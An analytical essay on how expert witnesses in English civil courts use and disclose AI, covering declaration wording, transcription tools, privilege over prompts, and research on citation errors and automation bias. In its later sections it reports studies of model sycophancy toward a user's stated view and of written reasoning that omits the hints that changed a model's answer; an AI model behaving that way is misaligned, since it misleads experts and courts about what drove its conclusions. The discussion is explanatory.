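Law360 reported uncertainty among lawyers over "influencing" in relation to witnesses of fact. The uncertainty is at least as serious for experts, who do more research than other witnesses.

The October wording sets no minimum for how much AI must influence a report before its use has to be disclosed. The surgeons on both sides might, for example, read an AI-written overview of tendon injuries before examining the roofer. One might disclose it, thinking it slightly affected the report, while the other doesn't, thinking it added nothing to years of training. Both would be honest, but only the first would give the opposing barrister something to ask about. The group wanted disclosure partly to keep a level playing field between experts, but a duty that careful people apply differently could give one side an advantage.

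Vagueness can also cost money. In Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that declarations about witness statements would lead to "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about side issues, with more expense and delay. The association supported a declaration for experts, but it was responding to the February version, which depended on whether the expert had used AI for anything beyond administrative tasks. Experts can usually answer that question of fact. The association might not be as happy with a test of influence.

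The working group focuses on the result of using AI rather than on the tool. It took this approach for witnesses of fact, but the reasoning also applies to experts because the key phrase is the same.

This convincingly answers one version of the objection. Word processors now offer to finish sentences, search engines put AI-written answers above their links, and document readers offer summaries, so experts can lose track of their AI use as easily as the group feared lawyers would. The group also acknowledged in February that what technically counts as "AI" is open to significant debate, although it thought the term might be clear enough for court rules. A duty based on tools would force the surgeon to investigate every program on the computer, whereas a duty based on results lets the surgeon ignore an AI feature that suggested the end of a word and think only about what reached the report.

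The reply is a weaker answer to the worry that AI influences an expert's thinking. A reader can see from the result what the report contains, but not why the expert came to believe it. The reply also depends on experts knowing when they have come across AI-generated material. A surgeon who reads a paragraph at the top of a search page may not notice that a language model wrote it.

Experts could apply the October test more easily by asking whether any fact, step of reasoning or conclusion in the report would probably be different if they hadn't used AI. This would exclude grammar corrections and unused suggestions, and would clearly cover the draft opinion and the scan. It helps less with the literature search, because the surgeon can't know what another search would have found. Smith's "may" suggests that experts should disclose their use of AI in such doubtful cases.

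A judge might read the word broadly for experts but narrowly for witnesses of fact. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of the statement, so a broad meaning could stop an honest witness from making the declaration merely because they had asked a chatbot about the events beforehand. An expert who had done the same would only have to add an explanation. But lawyers usually expect the same words in related rules to mean the same thing, and an expert who disclosed nothing could rely on the narrow meaning.

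Reed Smith warned, in an article about witness statements, that using AI could expose a person to a more intrusive investigation than they would otherwise have faced. Experts may face the same risk if a broad meaning requires them to declare trivial uses. The rule committee could prevent much of this by including worked examples in the revised guidance for experts that the group has recommended. The group has accepted that the distinctions between kinds of AI use "are not the same in different contexts", which is a good argument for giving experts and witnesses of fact separate examples.

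### Whether transcription is safe to exempt

The group treated transcription as administrative because a transcript is supposed to add nothing to what somebody said. JUSTICE, a legal charity, has challenged that assumption for the AI transcription tools that social workers use. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported the argument, which Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, made in a post on its website. The post is a legal analysis, and its main factual example comes from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

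Lefley is concerned about transcription tools that use a large language model to fill gaps with likely words when the audio is poor or contains a long silence. The transcript then reads better but is also more likely to contain things that nobody said. She says the makers of these tools have accepted a risk of hallucination "as a design choice" to improve performance.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found harmful hallucinations in real social work cases. In one, an AI-generated summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal ideation. Lefley pointed out that a local authority might rely on such a statement in care proceedings, where a court decides whether the state may intervene in a child's upbringing. One example can show how serious an error could be, but not how often such errors happen. The February exemption never covered summarising, but this summary came from a transcription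 product, and a busy professional may think of everything such a product creates as transcription.

The tools also make mistakes hard to prove. Lefley said that some delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent then says "I didn't say that", the court can't check the recording. A parent who did say it can also deny it, knowing that no recording survives. Lefley noted that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases. She thought it unrealistic to expect the companies that sell the tools to change them. JUSTICE wants judges, practitioners, social workers and the families affected to help settle standards for family cases, including how to preserve audio.

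The exemption seems reasonable for the surgeon's dictation. The surgeon knows what they meant to say and reads the text before signing it, so they should notice an invented sentence. The exemption seems less reasonable for a recorded examination. If the surgeon asks whether the shoulder hurt before the fall and the roofer only shrugs, the tool might insert "No" in the transcript. A month later, the surgeon might rely on that transcript to write that the roofer reported no earlier pain.

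Under the October wording, the surgeon should declare the use of AI because it has generated substantive content. The February wording may also require a declaration, because a tool that invents an answer fails the condition that it generate nothing of substance. Neither wording helps if the surgeon never notices the error, since experts can declare only what they know about. According to the interim report, no general rule requires even a lawyer who uses automatic transcription for a witness statement to verify the output. A recording would let the roofer's solicitor, the other side or the judge check the answer. For transcripts of what other people said, keeping the audio would therefore protect the court better than a declaration. A surgeon whose software deletes the audio has good reason to say in the expert report that the quotations come from an AI transcript.

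## What an expert would tell the solicitor and the court

The surgeon in the roofer's case would have to tell the solicitor about using AI before the work starts, and tell the court in the report. An email to the solicitor doesn't count as telling the court, because the judge and the other side don't normally see an expert's communications with the lawyers who hired them.

### When the instructions arrive

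Smith advised experts to check, when they receive instructions, whether intellectual property, data protection or regulatory rules prevent them from using AI. She also said it makes "good practical sense" to discuss any intended use with the solicitor, even if the instructions don't mention AI.

The surgeon would have the most difficulty with the 2,000 pages of medical records. They describe the roofer's health, which data protection law protects more strictly than most personal information, and the solicitor supplied them in confidence. The Expert Witness Institute warns that AI tools generally retain what users enter and that their providers may use it to provide services to others. The Academy of Experts classes putting confidential case data into a public AI tool as prohibited. The surgeon must therefore either use a tool whose terms keep the records private or read them without AI.

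The other checks are quicker. A hospital's journal subscription may forbid staff from uploading articles to an AI system, an employer or regulator may have its own policy, and the solicitor's engagement letter may ban AI altogether.

The Academy published its guidance on 30 January 2026. Minesh Tanna of the law firm Simmons & Simmons led the project. Tanna and Bridge noted in *AI in the witness box* that many experts were already using AI with little guidance. The Academy lists six purposes for which experts might use AI: learning about a technical subject, analysing data, checking their own work for errors, summarising documents, generating content, and communicating, for example through translation. In the Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave that April as Chancellor of the High Court, Birss said he checks his own work by giving each finished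 judgment to a secure version of Copilot and asking it to find internal inconsistencies.

The Academy sorts uses of AI into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk. Handing the whole job to an AI tool is prohibited. High-risk uses include generating an opinion, carrying out material analysis that an opinion will rely on, and recreating scenarios, such as a simulation of the roofer's fall. Research, grammar checks, administrative tasks and summaries that the opinion won't rely on are usually low-risk. Before going ahead with a high-risk use, the surgeon should tell the solicitor and make sure neither the lawyers nor the client object. For a low-risk use, the surgeon may not need to tell the solicitor but should be ready to explain the use in cross-examination.

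These categories are hard to apply to the medical records. An AI summary is low-risk if it only helps the surgeon find the right pages, but high-risk if the surgeon relies on it to write that the roofer had no earlier shoulder trouble. The surgeon may not know at the start which it will be. The Academy's table of examples also rates some uses, such as research on familiar topics, as medium-risk, but its main text has no separate rule for telling the solicitor about them. Its general advice is that an expert in any doubt should disclose. Smith's advice avoids the problem because it covers every intended use, and an expert can follow it in a few lines of an email.

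Reed Smith's *A I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement* (2026) advises solicitors to set out, at the start of every instruction, which AI tools an expert may use and when. It also advises them to warn the expert that undisclosed or improper use could lead to intrusive disclosure orders, or to a judge giving the evidence less weight or excluding it.

A solicitor can refuse to let the surgeon use AI, and the surgeon will then read the records unaided and probably charge for more hours. If the solicitor does allow it, they can't have the surgeon hide it from the court, which is entitled to know.

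### If the solicitor supplies a draft written by AI

In November 2025, Waksman complained about a solicitor who insisted on giving an expert an AI-generated draft report. According to the Law Gazette, he also couldn't see how an expert could appropriately accept the draft, even if the expert wanted to avoid a row and planned to dispose of it soon afterwards.

Even a surgeon who never uses the draft can't examine the roofer as if they had not read its fluent argument that the fall caused the tear. The surgeon may look for reasons to depart from the draft instead of working out an answer from the evidence. The solicitor also knows what the draft concluded, and may press the surgeon to explain any difference.

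Solicitors can properly shape a report by choosing the questions and supplying the documents. Under the 2014 guidance they may also ask for changes that make the report more accurate, complete or clear, as long as the changes don't distort the expert's true opinion. Giving the expert a ready-made draft goes further because it supplies the answers. This would be just as wrong if a person had written the draft, but AI makes it more tempting, because a solicitor with no medical training can now produce a plausible surgical report in minutes.

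The surgeon's safest course is to return the draft unread, explain why in writing and ask for an ordinary letter of instruction. If the solicitor insists, the surgeon can turn down the work or, if already acting in the case, ask the court for directions under rule 35.14. A surgeon who has already read the draft should say so in the report, because the draft is arguably part of the instructions, whose substance every report must state, and because the surgeon may be a poor judge of how much it influenced them.

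Waksman also told experts to "steer clear" of using AI "to answer the questions that is your job to answer", because this would compromise their independence. His advice sounds stricter than the working group's October recommendation, which would let an expert declare that AI had generated part of a report's substance. The two are compatible if declaring a use of AI doesn't always make it acceptable. A surgeon could use a model to measure the tear and then base an opinion on the measurement. But disclosure wouldn't make it acceptable for the surgeon to have a chatbot decide whether the fall caused the tear, because that is the question the court has asked the surgeon.

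### Checking the work and keeping a record

For each task, the Academy asks experts to compare tools, choose the most suitable one and understand how it works. It expects a tool trained on medical literature to be more reliable for a medical expert than a general chatbot. Experts should check the output against known facts and look up any source the tool cites. They are also responsible for finding out whether their assistants used AI. If a junior doctor used a chatbot to prepare the chronology of the roofer's treatment, the surgeon has to know this and be able to defend it.

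The Academy also recommends using the latest version of a tool. This is sensible for a chatbot but may be bad advice for the model that measures the scan. If researchers compared last year's version with human radiologists, their results apply to that version. A newer one may be more accurate, but the surgeon would have no published evidence of that.

The surgeon could check a summary for gaps without reading all the records by reading one important stretch in full, such as the GP's notes for the five years before the fall, and comparing it with the summary. The records may also contain AI-written text from other people, such as a physiotherapist's automatically generated notes. The Expert Witness Institute advises experts to be cautious with such documents.

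The Academy wants a written record of why the expert used AI, how they used the tool and its output, what went wrong and what safeguards they applied. The record should be detailed enough for a court to understand the reason for each step. For high-risk uses, it should also include details such as the prompts. The surgeon would be wise to save the answers too, because a saved prompt may not reproduce the answer they relied on. Birss pointed out in April that these systems don't always answer the same question in the same way.

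### Whether to make a declaration before the rules require it

The professional guidance on disclosure to the court is less demanding than Smith. The Academy asks experts only to "consider" disclosure. They should check whether any rule or professional duty requires it and talk to the instructing lawyers, since disclosure may be advisable even when it is unclear whether it is required. By March 2026, New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026) warned that courts might soon expect disclosure.

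The surgeon would be sensible to discuss the question with the solicitor, but the solicitor acts for a party that may want nothing awkward in the report. The surgeon has to make the final decision because the surgeon signs the report and owes the duty to the court. After Smith's speech, "the solicitor and I decided not to mention it" would be a weak answer in cross-examination.

Judges can still take the Academy's guidance into account. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that the judge in *Cornwall* discussed the guidance and regarded using Copilot to improve language and presentation as low-risk. The Expert Witness Institute tells members to make sure they understand any court guidance and case law on AI in expert evidence. The Institute's *Questions and Answers* explains that its advice notes on good practice don't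 bind members.

An expert may belong to several bodies whose advice differs. When the institute asked its members about the February consultation, Mosby invited views on how experts should handle such inconsistencies. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the working group's final report recommends adding good practice guidelines on AI to the 2014 guidance. This would partly solve the problem, because the 2014 guidance applies whatever body an expert belongs to.

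### What the declaration would contain

Like the working group, Smith wanted the declaration to give enough information for effective scrutiny. She suggested that it might include the methodology, confirmation that using AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, the name of the tool.

"Methodology" is better understood as an account of what the surgeon did, because the surgeon has no way to describe the inner workings of a language model. The surgeon would state the task, what material they gave the tool, what came out, how they checked it and where the result appears in the report. The other side's expert could then repeat the checks or look for what the surgeon missed.

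If the surgeon gives reasons for thinking AI was appropriate, the other side can test that judgment, which a bare confirmation would not allow. For example, the surgeon might say they used a scanning model because its makers designed it to measure shoulder tendons. If the makers in fact designed it only for knees and never tested it on shoulders, the opposing expert can point this out. The surgeon can draw these reasons from the checks the Academy recommends, such as checking what the tool was built for and where it tends to fail.

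### Whether to name the tool

Apart from the working group's worry about seeming to shift responsibility to the software, there are practical arguments for and against naming the tool.

If the surgeon names the scanning model and its version, the other side's expert can look up its published tests and known faults, or run the same scan through it. Naming the model takes only a few words and is much like naming the laboratory that analysed a sample, which experts would not find strange.

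Naming a general chatbot is less useful and may distract. Its maker can change the underlying model without renaming the product, so the other side may not be able to tell from "I used Copilot" which model the expert used. A barrister could spend time on the chatbot's well-known mistakes in unrelated cases instead of on how the surgeon used it. Some experts would struggle to name the model because their employer's software doesn't show whose model it runs on.

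Experts should normally give the name and version of a specialised measuring tool. Some might take Smith's "exceptionally" as permission to leave them out, so the rule committee would do better to base the naming requirement on whether the other side needs the name to test a result. For a chatbot, the surgeon could describe the type of tool in the report and keep its exact name on file in case someone asks.

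### An illustrative declaration

No official form exists yet. The following is an illustration of how the surgeon might declare three uses of AI:

> **Illustration only**
>
> I used AI for three tasks. First, a language model on a secure system listed 40 entries about the shoulder in 2,000 pages of medical records (paragraphs 12 to 18). I read those entries in the original. To test the list, I also read the GP's notes for the five years before the fall, and found a complaint of shoulder pain that the model had missed, which I discuss in paragraph 15. I have not read the other records in full. I considered the model suitable for finding entries, but not for establishing that there were no others. Second, [product and version], which its makers designed and tested for shoulder tendons, measured the tear on the scan at 32 millimetres (paragraph 21). I measured it by hand at 31, and the difference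 does not affect my opinion. Third, I asked a language model to criticise my draft. Its answer was that many older people have torn tendons without symptoms. I confirmed this in the two studies I cite, and added paragraph 27. I considered the model suitable for suggesting points to check, and I relied on the studies, not on its answer. I formed my opinion on the cause of the tear myself. I have kept my prompts and the answers.

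A declaration that is too vague to test might read:

> I used AI tools to help prepare this report. I have reviewed their output and take full responsibility for the contents.

The vague version would fit almost any report. The other side couldn't tell from it whether AI had corrected the punctuation or decided what caused the tear, or that the surgeon hadn't read most of the records. General assurances can also be wrong. In *Cornwall*, as The Transparency Project recounts, the social worker said that she had made limited use of Copilot, had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Her later reports still contained the chatbot's comments on its own drafting.

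The detailed version gives the opposing barrister more to ask about, especially the unread records, and the roofer's solicitor may not like that. But the surgeon hasn't read those records, whether or not the report discloses it. If it does, the defendant's expert can search them before trial, and the two surgeons can argue about what they contain.

### Whether the other side can obtain prompts, outputs and drafts

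Once the roofer's solicitor has served the report, the defendant's lawyers may want the surgeon's prompts, the AI's answers and any earlier drafts. Rule 35.6 lets them put written questions to the surgeon, but normally only once and only to clarify the report. To get the documents, they would have to overcome privilege, the right to withhold certain confidential material from an opponent even if it is relevant.

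Birss asked in April whether the privilege that protects legal advice could cover a person who gets that advice from a chatbot. He had asked the public version of ChatGPT about a builder who broke a window, and the exchange resembled a new client's first conversation with a lawyer. But in *Prudential* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend this privilege to legal advice from accountants. Anyone who wanted to extend it to chatbots would face the same objections.

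The surgeon isn't seeking legal advice, so the roofer's side would rely on litigation privilege instead. This privilege covers confidential communications with third parties, including experts, if the main purpose of the communication is to help with a court case that is under way or reasonably expected. It doesn't depend on whether the adviser is a lawyer.

Rule 35.10(4) removes privilege from an expert's instructions. But the court can't order disclosure of a specific document without reasonable grounds to doubt the report's summary of those instructions, and much the same limit applies to cross-examination about them. If the solicitor sent an AI-written draft, it probably counts as part of the instructions. A surgeon who mentions the draft in the summary may therefore avoid having to disclose it, while leaving it out could give the other side grounds to demand it.

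The surgeon's own drafts are generally protected from disclosure. In *Jackson v Marley Davenport* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that rule 35.10 doesn't entitle the other side to an expert's earlier report. A first draft written with a chatbot could well get the same protection, although a judge who knew about it might doubt that the final opinion was the surgeon's own.

Prompts and answers are harder to classify. They aren't instructions from the solicitor, so rule 35.10(4) neither removes their privilege nor protects them. The roofer's lawyers could argue that the surgeon created them for the case and that, like drafts, they show how an opinion developed. The defendant's lawyers could reply that typing into a machine isn't a communication with anyone, and that PD 35 already requires details of any material on which the surgeon relied. A court might reasonably protect the exchange in which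 the surgeon tested a draft opinion, but require details of the scan measurement because the report uses it. The roofer's barrister could raise the same privilege argument if the surgeon were asked about the prompts in court.

Privilege also depends on confidentiality, so the surgeon's choice of tool matters. The Judiciary's text of the April speech quotes *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a November 2025 Upper Tribunal decision that addressed lawyers' use of AI. The tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege.

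This may overstate what happens. The case was mainly about fake citations, and strangers can't normally look up what someone else typed into a chatbot. Privilege also belongs to the client, and the roofer would have a fair argument that a surgeon can't give it up without his permission. Birss accepted there might be more to say about what happens to information in public tools, but said nobody can assume it stays confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system could affect the client's privilege. He didn't discuss experts, but the same reasoning should help a surgeon who keeps the records on a secure system.

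The declaration could give the other side access to the surgeon's prompts and the AI's answers. Under rule 31.14(2), a party may apply to inspect a document that an expert's report mentions, and the last sentence of the illustration mentions both. The solicitor could still claim privilege, but might prefer to delete the sentence. Deleting it wouldn't guarantee that the record stays private, and the Academy tells experts to keep records that they are prepared to disclose in the proceedings. The surgeon should therefore write every prompt assuming that the opposing barrister may read it aloud. Asking the AI to "make this more helpful to the claimant" could destroy the surgeon's credibility, though asking it to "find weaknesses in this opinion" would do no harm.

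## How AI can distort an expert's evidence

Smith's main fear was that experts who outsource their opinions to AI will lose their "expert integrity", as she put it in the extract So relays. An expert can outsource an opinion without copying a word. The surgeon in the roofer's case might read a chatbot's confident paragraph on torn tendons, find nothing wrong with it and stop looking for other explanations. Experiments on doctors show how readily this happens, and tests of AI models show how often the models supply bad material.

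Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on expert witnesses. The evidence about their work consists of surveys and a few court judgments, so the figures have to come from medicine and general AI research. Doctors in these experiments usually work faster than an expert writing a report, and no barrister cross-examines them afterwards.

### False and misdescribed sources

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models without a search tool invent references. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it. In 55% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in four bibliographic indexes. That average includes small and old models, but the five models released in 2026 still invented a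 paper in 35% of responses and got every detail right in only 32%. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 missing references were fabrications that had reached print, so in those cases there was no real paper for the models to name.

An invented paper is easy to expose because the other side only has to search for its title. Wrong details in a citation to a real paper are harder to spot. When a response led to a real paper, the author list was right only about half the time, and the usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the requests but invented 21% of the references it gave.

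Models do better when they can choose what to cite. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, again without a search tool. They confirmed 78% of the references at low "reasoning effort", a setting that limits how much computation the model does before answering, and 85% at high effort. Some of the rest may also be real, because a real paper can fail to match.

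Web search doesn't remove the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in answers from ten search-enabled systems, all from 2025 or earlier. They found that between 3% and 13% of the links had probably never existed. This fault is easy to fix, since dead links fell below 1% when the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links.

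Checking whether a real source supports the claim is harder. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. The true figures may be better. The researchers cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, at least for the relevance check, and according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), shortening sources inflates the apparent rate of unsupported claims severalfold. The problem was smaller in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of three models on biomedical questions. Between 11% and 16% of its citations to real papers didn't support the claim, although nearly half of them supported it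 only in part.

Van Dort and Heuss traced one cause inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), which describes their work, concludes that a well-formed citation is not in itself evidence that the statement came from that source.

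An AI summary can also mislead when all its citations are sound. Suppose the surgeon asks an AI for the evidence on whether falls tear shoulder tendons. Three studies find that they do, two find it only in younger patients, and one finds no link. The AI cites all six and concludes that falls are an established cause. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use the term "smoothing" for drawing a conclusion that is firmer or broader than the documents behind it. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. In every test, at least 22% of the main conclusions were rated materially too strong, rising to between 85% and 93% for the worst system, Gemini Deep Research. Another AI model did the rating, and a human checker agreed with only 62% of its "materially too strong" ratings, so the exact rates are uncertain.

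Smoothing is particularly harmful in an expert report because PD 35 requires a summary of the range of opinion, and smoothing hides that range. Part of the cause is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited pages and otherwise worked from search results. When the researchers gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. So the surgeon would do better to upload the articles, if the licence allows it, than to ask the model to search, but would still have to read the articles.

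### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even against one's own knowledge. Checking takes attention, and people give less of it to a system that has usually been right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that language models worsen this bias because their fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

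The study closest to an expert's work is probably *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), who gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

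These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the AI may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, the result suggests that the usual advice to check every source may not be enough. A surgeon who looks up a citation, finds a real article and reads a sentence that seems to fit may trust a wrong answer more than if the AI had cited nothing. The surgeon also needs to look for evidence against the answer, which the AI may not have cited.

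Experience gives experts some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those given a version with planted errors did significantly worse.

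Researchers planted the errors in both experiments, so they were more frequent than a good tool's own errors would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a specialised tool for reading lung tissue. The tool's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists were led into error by adopting a wrong prediction in 12, or 0.2% of all readings. These low rates are reassuring about the tool, but less so about the pathologists, who were misled by a tenth of its mistakes. It would be sensible for the surgeon to ask first how often the scanning model is wrong, and only then how well a human check would catch its errors.

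### Starting from an AI draft

Anchoring is the pull that a first figure or answer exerts on later judgment. A person can be anchored without accepting the suggestion outright, and researchers often measure the pull as the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the surgeon first puts the chance that the fall caused the tear at 40%. A chatbot's answer is 80%, and the surgeon settles on 60%. The surgeon has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The move matters because a civil claimant has to show that the fall more likely than not caused the tear, and the chatbot's answer has shifted the surgeon's estimate from below 50% to above it.

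Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested whether AI estimates anchor the judgement of 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and time pressure increased its influence. More experienced experts relied on it less. The experts performed better overall with AI, but wrong AI advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

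Moving towards advice is often rational. If the adviser is as good as the expert and has worked independently, meeting halfway should usually give a better estimate. But this creates a difficulty for a court, because the surgeon's report gives 60% as one person's opinion when it combines the surgeon's original estimate with the chatbot's. The other side can question the surgeon about the original estimate but has no way to question the chatbot about its estimate.

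A draft report may influence an expert more than a number does, because it also sets the order of the argument and the choice of facts. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each saw 18 messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. An expert should read a report more carefully than a doctor reads a routine message, but a missing fact is hard to notice in any draft.

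*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers evidence on the other side. It reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where some doctors worked with material from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers could do little better than guess which notes came from those doctors and which came from doctors who had worked without it. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But comparing many notes would probably not reveal that the chatbot had misled one doctor about one patient, which matters because a court deals with one case at a time.

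Experts can limit anchoring by writing down their provisional opinion before they consult AI. A dated note wouldn't stop the surgeon from moving to 60%, but it would show that the surgeon began at 40%. The surgeon could then explain in the report what justified the change, and readers would see that the chatbot's disagreement is a weak reason.

### Prompts that carry one side's case

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too agreeable.

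This matters in litigation because experts receive their facts from one party. The surgeon may paste into a chatbot a solicitor's letter describing a healthy roofer whose shoulder failed the moment he hit the ground. The defendant's expert may paste in a letter describing the same roofer as a man in his fifties who has done heavy overhead work for years. Each expert may get a fluent answer that favours the side that wrote the letter, and may mistake it for a neutral second opinion.

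The 2014 guidance's test of independence is whether an expert would give the same opinion if the opposing party gave the same instructions. This test could miss sycophancy, because the two letters emphasise different things. The surgeon might honestly say that the same letter from the defendant's solicitor would have led to the same opinion, even though the defendant's solicitor would never have written that letter.

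There is little direct evidence on partisan prompts. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that overstatement was worse when a question presupposed a choice, such as which of two methods was more promising and why. The model dropped important qualifications to justify its choice. They didn't quantify this effect. They also cite a 2026 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, which found that AI research tools remained one-sided on questions open to debate. Neither finding shows how much a solicitor's letter would change a medical opinion. There is better evidence that a biased answer can do harm once it reaches a professional. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the effect.

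The surgeon can easily test for the problem by asking the AI the same question in two separate conversations, giving it a different party's account of the facts in each. If the answer changes, the surgeon should find out which fact changed it and whether the medical evidence justifies the difference. An answer that changes because of the letter's tone is worthless as a second opinion. The opposing expert would need the surgeon's prompts to run the same test, so the other side has a practical reason to want them.

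### Why AI-assisted reasoning is hard to test in court

When an engineer calculates the load on a beam, the other side's engineer can repeat the calculation, but a chatbot's answer is harder to repeat because most chatbots choose each word partly at random. When Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for references at two levels of effort, only about 37% of the references in the low-effort lists also appeared in the high-effort ones. The change of setting explains some of the difference, and two different lists can both be good. But a surgeon who writes that no study links a particular kind of fall to a particular kind of tear may be relying on a list that could have been different on another day.

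The model may also have changed or been withdrawn by the time of the trial. A surgeon might sign a report in January and give evidence 18 months later, after the provider has replaced the model several times. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was available for only a few days, so an expert who had relied on it could not have shown a court how it behaved. A saved conversation records what the model wrote but doesn't let anyone ask the model a new question. An expert who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can avoid this problem by keeping the model file and the settings.

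Barristers usually test an expert's opinion by asking why the expert holds it. Many AI models now write out their reasoning, which looks as if it could answer that question. Researchers call this written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the model's answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a prompt, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Mobini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. A solicitor's letter in a prompt could act as a much longer hint. The model might then give a purely medical argument for the claimant, with nothing in it to show that the letter had changed its conclusion.

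Mobini and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's summaries of its own reasoning for signs of care, such as considering whether a reference really existed. At a given level of effort, the references were no more reliable when the summary described more checking. The model had no search tool, so it couldn't look anything up. An expert who reads "I verified these sources" in such a summary therefore has no more reason to believe the sources are real. A specialist may still spot a mistake in written reasoning, but that reasoning can't replace evidence of how the model reached its answer.

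People don't always know why they believe things either, so a surgeon's confident explanation in court may be a rationalisation. But the court can test that explanation against the scans, the records and the medical literature. It can test an opinion that began with a chatbot the same way, provided the surgeon can justify every step without referring to the chatbot's answer. Where the surgeon can't, as with a scan measurement that no human could make by hand, the court needs published error rates for the version of the tool that was used.

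### The case for using the better tool

The study by Chanda and colleagues, which exposed doctors' trust in false support, also contains good evidence for using AI. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% once the doctors saw the AI's answers, which led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. The questions were multiple choice and the doctors first answered without help, so an expert with a library and several weeks might gain less. But in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional reference material, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. An earlier trial with GPT-4 found no significant improvement.

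AI can also make a report more complete. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study in which GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, answered eight questions about journal articles on weather modelling with 86% to 98% accuracy. A person reading 2,000 pages of medical records will also miss things, and doesn't have to declare an error rate.

These results support a serious argument against treating the avoidance of AI as the safe choice. Rule 35.3 requires experts to help the court. If an AI check would have found the GP's note of earlier shoulder pain, a surgeon who refused to run one helped the court less, however independent the opinion. Once such checks become normal practice, a client who sues an expert may argue that skipping one was negligent. Smith herself said that the future belongs to experts who understand both AI's limitations and its capabilities.

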